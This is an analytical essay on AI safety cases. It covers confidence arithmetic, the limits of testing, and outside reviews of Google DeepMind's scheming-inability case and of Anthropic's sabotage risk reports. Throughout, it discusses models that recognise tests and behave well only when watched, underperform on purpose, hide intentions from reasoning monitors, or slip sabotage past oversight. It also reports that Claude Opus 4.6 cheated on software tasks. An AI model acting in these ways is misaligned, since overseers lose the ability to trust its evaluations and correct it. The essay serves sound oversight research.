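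A model with a hidden aim, unlike a propeller, might recognise a test and behave well until its release. This would weaken a safety argument in at least two ways. Good results would be almost as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, and the same doubt would undercut the evidence from every behavioural test in the case.

Missing a defeater is also more dangerous when the system faces an attacker than when failures happen at random. Suppose there are 1,000 ways around a system's safeguards and the developer has blocked 999 of them. If failures happened at random, only about 1 in 1,000 would get through, but a determined attacker will keep looking for the way that is still open and can then use it every time.

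There are good replies to Shlegeris. Researchers may eventually learn to make models without hostile aims, and Shlegeris accepts that a safety case would not then have to treat the model as an adversary. The comparison with aircraft is also useful because it shows how far AI developers are from the assurance that people expect of other dangerous technology. And nothing in Assurance 2.0 prevents a reviewer from raising "the model may be deceiving us" as a defeater, though it is difficult to answer. Engineers have tried to adapt safety cases to deliberate attacks, but Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that safety and security cases have historically been separate fields.

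Their proposal to start the argument earlier could help with this problem, because the model can't influence some of the evidence from development. If a developer removed instructions for making pathogens from the training data before training began, the model could not have faked the removal, although it might still work out some of the missing information from other material. Records of training meant to make the model honest are weaker evidence, because a model that had learned to deceive its developer could have gone through the same training.

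## How confident must the developer be that the claim is true?

Even a developer with good evidence from every stage of development could be wrong about its model. A claim such as "the chance that this model causes a catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000" is about the level of risk. Confidence is how strongly the argument and evidence justify believing that claim. People easily confuse risk and confidence because both can be probabilities. Barrett and colleagues compare the developer to a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny, and whose sunny forecasts are right 95% of the time. The 95% corresponds to confidence because it measures how far to trust the forecaster, rather than describing the weather.

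### Combining the risk with the doubt

Suppose a developer is 95% confident in the 1-in-10,000 claim, and that if the claim is wrong, the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. (These numbers are invented.) The overall chance of a catastrophe is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.0051

or about 0.5%, which is roughly 50 times the risk in the claim. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. If the developer claimed a risk of one in a million with the same confidence, the total would still be about 0.5%. If it kept the original claim and raised its confidence to 99%, the total would fall to about 0.11%.

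Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives a similar example from aviation. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner designs have at most a 1-in-10-million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a 1-in-100 chance. A passenger on a brand-new design who knows nothing else about it faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the certified figure. This can happen even if everyone is honest. Strigini argues that even the best analyses by the best people can't justify complete confidence in such a low number.

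The same arithmetic gives the confidence a developer needs. Let R be the acceptable risk, r the risk in the claim and q the risk if the claim is wrong. The most doubt the developer can afford is

d = (R − r) / (q − r)

Suppose the developer's share of the risk budget is 1 in 2,000, as in the earlier example. If it claims a risk of 1 in 10,000, and the risk would be 10% if that claim were wrong, then d is 0.4% and the developer has to be 99.6% confident in the claim. If it claimed a risk of exactly 1 in 2,000, it would have to be certain.

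A weaker claim can sometimes serve a developer better because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, the developer may be able to hold it with more confidence. If the developer were 99% confident that the risk was at most 1 in 1,000, the overall chance of a catastrophe would be about 0.2%, less than half the chance under the bolder claim.

The developer can also limit the damage if the claim is wrong. Strigini notes that safety analyses often contain material that could support a weaker backup claim, such as that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 even if it is not 1 in 10 million. This material would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but Strigini thinks regulators are right to like seeing it. Suppose an AI developer released its model only to a few monitored customers, and this kept the risk to 1% even if the main claim was wrong. The overall risk would fall from 0.5% to 0.06%,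 and the confidence needed to meet the 1-in-2,000 limit would fall from 99.6% to about 96%.

Frequent flights soon reveal a bad airliner design, but the AI developer learns much less from a year without a catastrophe. Even if its safety claim is wrong, there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe will occur that year, so observing none lowers the developer's doubt about the claim only from 5% to about 4.5%.

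The 10% is the least reliable number here. If the claim is wrong, the real risk could be 1 in 9,000, or disaster could be nearly certain, and the developer has to average over possibilities it doesn't understand well. It should therefore give reasons for this figure too, especially if it chooses a low one.

### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence for one small part of the cyber case, the seven-day claim about detecting a novel attack and taking the system offline. Somebody has to judge seven things:

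- whether the evidence supports each of the three subclaims, about detecting an attack, revising the safety case and shutting the system down
- whether the side-claim attached to each piece of evidence is true, for example that the shutdown drill resembled a real emergency
- whether the three activities would follow each other without delay

They first gave the components invented probabilities between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these gives 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. Their other method adds up the doubts about the components, which come to 150%, so it can't guarantee any confidence in the claim.

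They then worked backwards. If all seven components have the same probability, each has to be about 99.3% for the developer to be 95% confident in the seven-day claim. The two methods agree almost exactly:

- Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952.
- Adding the doubts gives 1 − (7 × 0.007) = 0.951.

The first calculation assumes that the components are independent, so learning that one is false doesn't change how likely the others are to be true. That assumption is doubtful here, since Barrett and colleagues note that the same team and budget might support all three activities. The second calculation doesn't assume independence, although they write that it does. As with the risk budget, the sum of doubts is an upper limit on the overall doubt however the components are connected. Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed both methods, present the sum as the more conservative method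 and one that works for related claims.

Both calculations are pessimistic because they treat every component as necessary, when a developer that is slow at one step might make up the time at another. The 99.3% figure also assumes equal doubt about each component. If the developer were only 95% sure of one component, it would have to be certain of the other six.

A full safety case is much larger than this fragment. If it had 100 components, each with 99.3% confidence, multiplying them would give just under 50% confidence overall. To get back to 95%, the developer would need about 99.95% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify even 99.3% for a judgement about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable product within a day.

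The methods also give lower scores to more thorough arguments, because the calculated confidence falls whenever an author writes down another necessary assumption, even if the argument already relied on it. Bloomfield and Rushby had allowed assessors to adjust the results by hand, but Barrett and colleagues object that this is subjective and makes assessments hard to compare.

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that they no longer recommended either calculation for general use, because the results are very conservative and depend little on how the argument works. Their new method takes account of why a claim has several subclaims. If the subclaims address the same danger in different ways, confidence can rise as one moves up the argument. The 99.3% figure is therefore a fair warning about any argument that fails if any one of its steps fails, but it is not a general standard for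 AI safety cases.

### Language models as a panel of experts

One way to estimate the probabilities before combining them is the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel ran for up to five rounds and stopped early if its answers were close enough together. The final estimate gave more weight to panellists whose answers changed least between rounds.

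Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters (its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened), even though the humans sometimes had more than six months of extra information.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight doubts listed in the cyber template. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 66% for evaluators choosing biased tasks under pressure, but gave only 19% to models scheming to get around fine-tuning. When they repeated the whole process ten times, the standard deviation of each estimate was between 4 and 7 percentage points.

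They count this consistency as an advantage, because an outsider can rerun the process and get a similar answer. But fifty copies of one model probably have the same blind spots, whatever roles they play, and a biased panel can be wrong by the same amount every time. Even the variation between runs is several times larger than the 0.7% doubt allowed for each component of the seven-day claim.

Good forecasts about public events also don't show that the panel can judge a safety case. Researchers could check the Metaculus answers, but nobody knows how often AI executives ignore an emergency procedure, because there have been few chances to find out. A stronger model would probably make better forecasts, but its developer would have the same trouble checking them. Barrett and colleagues expect people to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from language models.

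### What testing can show

For some claims, a developer can replace opinions with test results. If a model fails in a fraction p of uses, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when no failures occur in testing. If the real rate were any higher, the tests would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

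| Claimed failure rate | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence | Clean tests needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

Ten thousand tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.03%. One failure would raise that bound to about 0.047%.

The probability that the claim is true also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before testing, so it is not quite the 95%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say that calculations with and without these prior beliefs generally agree to within a factor of ten, unless people start with extremely strong beliefs.

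At 10 million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.03% means 3,000 failures a day. That may be acceptable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are working instructions for a biological weapon.

Testing many copies of a system at once doesn't shorten the test enough when the required failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

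Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them helps less. A repair can also introduce a new bug.

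Confidence in a very low failure rate therefore has to come mostly from sources other than testing. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but is willing to test it for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before testing starts. A good development process gives only modest support for that belief. If a method has succeeded in all ten of its previous uses and nothing else is known about it, their formula gives it an 11-in-12 chance of succeeding next time.

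AI developers can run millions of prompts quickly, which gives them an advantage over makers of flight controls. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on the earlier paper, note that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up and the method of judging the results are trustworthy. If an automated grader misses half of a model's harmful answers at random, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. If it always misses one kind of harmful answer, the developer learns nothing about that kind, however many prompts they run.

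### When the model recognises a test

The 3/n rule requires tests that are independent and representative of real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that engineers cannot use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. Attackers make this problem worse for AI because they look for prompts that the testers left out.

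A model that could recognise tests would break both conditions. If it recognised every test and behaved perfectly in them, it would pass any number of tests. Suppose instead that it recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but does something harmful in 1% of the uses it takes to be real. It would misbehave in only 1 test in 10,000, so it would have about a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests. If it passed, the developer would conclude that the failure rate was at most 0.03%. The rate after release would be 1%, more than 30 times as high, if the model correctly took its users to be real.

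The tests would not be independent either. If an oddly neat set of files lets the model detect that one exercise is artificial, the same clue will probably appear in thousands of others. Running more of them would make the result look stronger without giving the developer much new evidence.

Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real use. This works better for ordinary requests than for catastrophes, because nobody can stage a real catastrophe. If a model might recognise tests, the developer needs some evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

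### A second line of argument

Suppose a developer has two arguments for the same claim, and either would be enough by itself. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the other, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. For the 1-in-10,000 claim, adding the second argument would lower the overall chance of a catastrophe from about 0.5% to 0.035%, which is within the 1-in-2,000 limit.

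Now suppose both arguments assume that the testers drew out the model's full abilities, and there is a 2% chance that they didn't. Each argument still has a 5% chance of being wrong in total, but the chance that both are wrong is now about 2.1%, more than eight times as high as before. The overall chance of a catastrophe is about 0.2%, which is over the limit. Adding a third or fourth argument with the same assumption could never bring the chance that all of them are wrong below 2%.

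Aerospace engineers hoped to gain reliability in a similar way, by having separate teams each write a version of a program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each of three versions fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

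One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain. If two AI monitors each miss 10% of the harmful actions in the hardest 1% of cases and catch everything else, each misses 1 harmful action in 1,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same action 1 time in 1,000,000. Instead, both miss it 1 time in 10,000, even if the teams that built the monitors never spoke to each other.

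Such a connection is also hard to discover by testing. Butler and Finelli describe three versions that each fail about once in 10,000 hours and fail together about once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent. They would then calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times lower than the real one.

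A developer should look for arguments that would fail for different reasons. Barrett and colleagues consider two ways to detect new cyberattacks: analysing criminals' discussions on the dark web and sharing reports between companies' security teams. The second method adds a lot only if it tends to detect attacks that the first one misses. Similarly, a developer might argue both that its model lacks a dangerous ability and that monitoring would catch any attempt to use it. If the first argument is wrong because the model hid the ability, the model may also be good at hiding from the monitors. Evidence that the developer removed the relevant information from the training data would complement the monitoring argument better.

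### Are the numbers worth having?

Many safety engineers think putting a number on confidence does more harm than good. Barrett and colleagues report that Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, make the most detailed case against quantifying confidence. They reviewed twelve techniques for NASA and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. Most of the techniques' inventors had only worked through an example in which the answer looked plausible. For nine of the techniques, Graydon and Holloway found a case with an implausible result, often by slightly changing the inventors' own examples. They worry that the appearance of rigour could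 persuade decision-makers to trust nonsense, and conclude that the techniques need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

Numbers are also easy to misread. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, give the example of someone who hears that confidence is 0.93 and thinks the system has a 7% chance of failing. They also ask why 0.93 should be acceptable if 0.92 is not. Their alternative, Certus, lets engineers record confidence in terms such as "high" or "very low", each covering a range of values with no sharp boundaries. These terms better reflect how vague people's judgements are. But a developer that can tolerate only 0.4% doubt needs to know whether "very high" means 95% or 99.9%.

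Bloomfield and Rushby describe disasters of both kinds. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the Challenger accident, managers relied on numerical estimates of risk even though engineers were seriously concerned about the seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids the counterexamples that Graydon and Holloway found. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that engineers would get trustworthy results from the method on real systems.

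A better defence of the numbers is that people learn something by estimating them. In the seven-day example, Barrett and colleagues calculated that resolving the doubt about undetected attacks would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving the doubt about executives ignoring the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 20%. The inputs were invented, so none of these figures means much by itself. But a team with real estimates could use such a comparison to decide what to work on first, and could check whether the order changed under different assumptions. Reviewers could also challenge any specific estimate they thought was far too high.

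Littlewood and Strigini (2011) add that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it. They count it as a benefit of the method when a calculation shows that a developer has limited grounds for confidence before release. Their reply is strongest against people who would respond to Graydon and Holloway by approving systems on judgement alone, since nobody has shown that unaided judgement is reliable at these levels either.

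A numerical estimate of confidence is most useful when it falls well below the required level. Suppose a developer needs to be 99.6% confident that its model is safe enough, but its own generous estimates give 95%. The developer has not shown that the model is safe enough, and small corrections to the estimates won't change that. If the estimates give 99.7%, the answer depends on differences of a fraction of a percent that nobody can measure, so a reviewer should examine the argument before giving the figure any weight.

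## What have outside reviewers found in real AI safety cases?

Two outside groups have examined AI companies' safety arguments in detail. A team of safety engineers and AI specialists reviewed a safety case from Google DeepMind, working almost entirely from published material. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to confidential evidence. Both found serious gaps in the arguments, but neither concluded that the models posed a high risk of catastrophe.

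### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

A model is scheming if it covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe an argument with two premises:

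1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Stealth here means getting around the people and software that oversee the model, and situational awareness means the model's understanding of itself and its situation. Because Google DeepMind made an inability argument, it didn't have to show that the model had no hidden aim, which would have been much harder.

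The conclusion follows if both premises are true. To support the first, Google DeepMind relied on published work about situational awareness and on a comparison with its own staff. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be about as skilled as those people to succeed. To support the second, it gave the model sets of proxy tasks that tested each ability.

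Unlike the first premise, the second has a backup, because it holds if the model lacks either ability. But a model that deliberately did badly on both sets of tests would make both claims about its abilities wrong at once.

### How the review worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of work for one person. Google DeepMind explained what it meant by the top-level claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that team member Robin Bloomfield helped invent, so the review is not a neutral test of that method.

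Each member of the team first read the case alone and wrote down concerns, so that the first person to speak wouldn't steer everyone else. The team then checked the case's logic, made its own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, and wrote three countercases. As Leveson recommends, its members tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

The reviewers also praised Google DeepMind for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do, listing some of the defeaters itself and releasing its tests for others to use. The explicit argument gave them more to criticise than a vaguer one would have.

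### A claim with missing definitions

The safety case did not define "severe harm". Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues replied that until society does, the developer must say what its own case covers. To continue, they defined severe harm as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

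The safety case also didn't specify exactly which system it covered or where that system would be used. "Gemini 2.5 Pro" could mean the language model alone, or the model with its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" might mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. A mistake by a research assistant that can only read papers would do far less damage than one by an agent that can change Chrome's code.

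The case also left unclear how long it would remain valid. It relies on the model lacking situational awareness, but the company will be trying to build that ability because it makes a model more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

Their own list of dangers included one that is easy to miss when a case covers a single model. A model too weak to cause a disaster could still damage the company's safety systems, perhaps by writing poor monitoring code, and a more capable successor could exploit the flaws. This could happen even if the first model had no hidden aim, because staff who relied on it too heavily could let the systems decay.

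Some of these gaps may exist only in the published case. Google DeepMind could have had a description of the system, a list of hazards and a definition of severe harm that it didn't publish. The reviewers could show that the published case was incomplete, but they could not tell how much of the missing work the company had done.

### What the tests supported

The reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the results moderately supported two narrow claims: that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks, and that it did not reliably show the particular aware behaviours those tasks measured. They found only weak support for the claims the argument needed, which were that the model lacked these abilities in real use.

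The argument was weaker where it moved from test results to real use. The awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the stealth tests overlapped, so they provided less evidence than the same number of independent tests would have. A model with more tools or a longer history of earlier work might do better than it did in testing. Google DeepMind also had no proof that the model had not underperformed on purpose.

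The team gave these judgements in words because its members thought numbers would be too subjective. The two people who did the weighing said it forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, but that its results weren't directly useful. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to calculate how far to trust an AI safety case, because one of the method's inventors was on the team.

Google DeepMind acknowledged several defeaters and said its case would still hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risk from any of them or explain why that risk was acceptable. This left the top-level claim unsupported under Assurance 2.0, so the reviewers did not assess confidence in it.

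One of the countercases is much the same as Feakins and colleagues' objection that tests of a finished model are not enough without evidence about how the company develops its products and manages safety. Another is an objection to comparing AI systems with human staff. AI systems work faster than people, can produce more than anyone can check, and may all make the same mistake at once, while the people overseeing them get tired and come to trust them.

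### Do CrowdStrike and Knight Capital refute the argument?

Google DeepMind's comparison with its staff relies on the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The safety case cites threat modelling and examples as evidence, but Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found only a short paragraph, with no formal threat model or worked examples. They offer two counterexamples to the claim.

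On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, people working under ordinary controls caused the damage without hiding anything.

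The CrowdStrike failure refutes the claim as worded. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its $460 million loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

Neither incident involved a hidden aim, so they are weaker evidence about sabotage than about accidents. As an invented example, suppose that reviewers at software companies catch 999 of every 1,000 dangerous changes, and that engineers accidentally submit 10,000 such changes a year. About ten will get through each year, and some may cause disasters. But a saboteur with one chance would still fail 99.9% of the time. The accidents show that oversight sometimes fails, but not that someone without great skill could make it fail on purpose.

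An AI model might have far more than one chance, though. If it submitted 1,000 dangerous changes over a year, and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting through, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one did. An employee repeatedly caught doing this would be fired, but engineers used to a model's honest mistakes might correct each change and carry on, so the model wouldn't need to be especially stealthy.

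The counterexamples therefore leave the first premise with little support, but they do not show it is false. Google DeepMind could strengthen the premise by describing which changes a model can make, who checks them, and what happens after several suspicious changes. It could also narrow the conclusion to settings where no single change can do severe harm.

### A safety case with no known decision

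The reviewers were unsure whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standards appropriate to a deployment decision. That was a reasonable way to find out how far the case was from meeting those standards, but if it was written only as research, it would be unfair to criticise it for falling short of them. The reviewers also say that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

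Not knowing whether the company relied on the case is a problem for outsiders. If it did, the weak evidence about stealth matters a great deal, and if it didn't, the public hasn't seen the argument it used instead.

### METR's first review of Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a misaligned model's autonomous actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes ten weeks of work, during which METR's staff read the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team and sample data from the company's tests.

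METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to perform badly on certain tests. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies.

One item on the list concerned the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic monitors for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for reasoning that looks bad, the model may keep its bad intentions but learn not to write them down. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nobody could have found this mistake by reading the published argument, and Anthropic apparently hadn't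 known about it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It disputed part of the reasoning about whether Opus 4 could hide its aims, because the model might conceal a simple motive by something like instinct, without writing about it. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model had not recognised its alignment tests as tests. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues and the published version lists 12, largely because Anthropic had since improved its report.

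### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 people

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it marked itself "Uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment.

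METR expected that the model could recognise many of the artificial scenarios in that assessment. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the assessment had missed. For example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks. None of this behaviour was very severe, but it suggested that worse might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic was also monitoring only about 10% of the use of Claude Code, its coding tool, and METR recommended raising this to nearly all of it. If the monitored sessions were a random tenth, a single act of sabotage had a 90% chance of occurring in an unmonitored session.

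Anthropic told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than the published score implied. This slightly reassured METR about the ability the experiment tested, but also made it slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed errors.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher. It reported that none thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. But at first, three had said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then counted them as saying no.

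METR returned to this survey in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which it published in May, and found further problems:

- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If every employee had privately put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think it had pressed them hard, but saw only summaries of the conversations.
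- The survey's heading told employees that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a risk level in or out, and a table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- One of the five never directly answered the question. As METR (2026) explained, Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

The most worrying of these is the selective follow-up. Anthropic may have been right that the five had misunderstood the question, but some of the other eleven may have misunderstood it in the opposite direction, and nobody checked. As with the bad pressure readings on Deepwater Horizon, people investigated only the results that pointed to danger.

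Anthropic's reasoning also had a gap that a better survey would not have closed. Anthropic argued that risks from automated research were low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate it. METR replied that a model could dramatically speed up AI research while people still chose the direction of the research, and that this could also be dangerous.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

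In May, METR concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but that the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to establish this. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

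This is consistent, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion and a reviewer may know things that the author left out. But the evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so it could not have justified the release.

Public use is also much better evidence about a model's abilities than about its goals. Suppose that if Opus 4.6 could automate research, there would be a 90% chance of someone noticing and saying so within a few months. The absence of such reports is then ten times as likely if the model lacks the ability. A model with a hidden aim might behave well in ordinary use, so suppose there is only a 5% chance that the aim would cause a visible incident in that time. The absence of incidents is then only about 1.05 times as likely if the model has no hidden aim. METR's March review also gave some weight to weeks of use without major incidents, which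 was reasonable evidence about the model's abilities but very weak evidence about its goals.

A reviewer's agreement with the conclusion doesn't carry over to the next model either. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's agreement in May applied to one conclusion about one model, not to the company's method, which METR considered inadequate.

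METR's grading scale makes it easy to overlook the difference between a correct conclusion and an argument that supports it. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is serious enough to make METR disagree with the report's main conclusion. In May it found several "significant" issues and no critical ones, but it added that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have called some of them critical. A reader who sees no critical issues may think the argument works. Reviewers should grade the conclusion and the argument separately, because a regulator that puts the burden of proof on the developer needs to know whether the developer has met it.

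### Access and control over the text

METR's staff could find the mistake about training pressure because Anthropic let them ask questions. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case had to guess at basic facts about the system. Access also varies a lot between reviews of the same company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which they call relatively lightweight. Two weeks later METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

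| Review | Confidential evidence | Developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, calls with staff | Could review it before publication; made no changes |
| Sabotage risk, Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto it; METR reworded one minor issue |
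| Google DeepMind's scheming case (April 2026) | None, apart from a clarification of the main claim | Could comment on a draft |
| Automated research, Opus 4.6 (May 2026) | Survey questions, an internal review, some monitoring results | Could redact or veto it; made no redactions |
| Misalignment, August report (October 2026) | Internal version of the report | Could redact or veto it; made no redactions |
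| Speed of AI research (November 2026) | Extensive internal data and interviews | Could redact it; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

When outside reviewers get deeper access, the public seems to see less of the evidence they rely on, because more of it is confidential. Anthropic said its November redactions removed information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and which kinds of evidence were missing, but readers mostly have to trust its interpretation of the evidence. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

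The same assessment shows why someone outside the company should see the private version. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Though not false, the public statement left out most of the doubt, much as the summaries that reached Columbia's managers did.

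A veto is more worrying than redaction, because the public might never learn what a vetoed review said. METR's one safeguard in the spring was permission to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so people might have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

### Time, independence and the power to say no

The review of Google DeepMind's case took four person-months and covered only one round of argument, with no reply from the company. Developers who release models every few months won't want to wait that long for each round. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to evaluate the model. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and called its assessment preliminary. The more thorough reviews of Opus 4.6 came out after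 the public had been using the model for weeks or months.

Reviewers could do thorough work in time for a decision if they started before the model was finished. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. For the November assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The assessment took more labour than the Google DeepMind review, and most of that work addressed one question.

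METR took no payment for this work, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

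METR has publicly said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that a survey result was wrong, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply tell the company what it wants to hear. In its reviews of Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and the July models, though, METR accepted that the risk was low. That may well be because the risk was low, but it means nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

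Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. METR's criticism has usefully led Anthropic to correct its reports, but correcting a report does not make a model safer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August report when Mowshowitz (2026) discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

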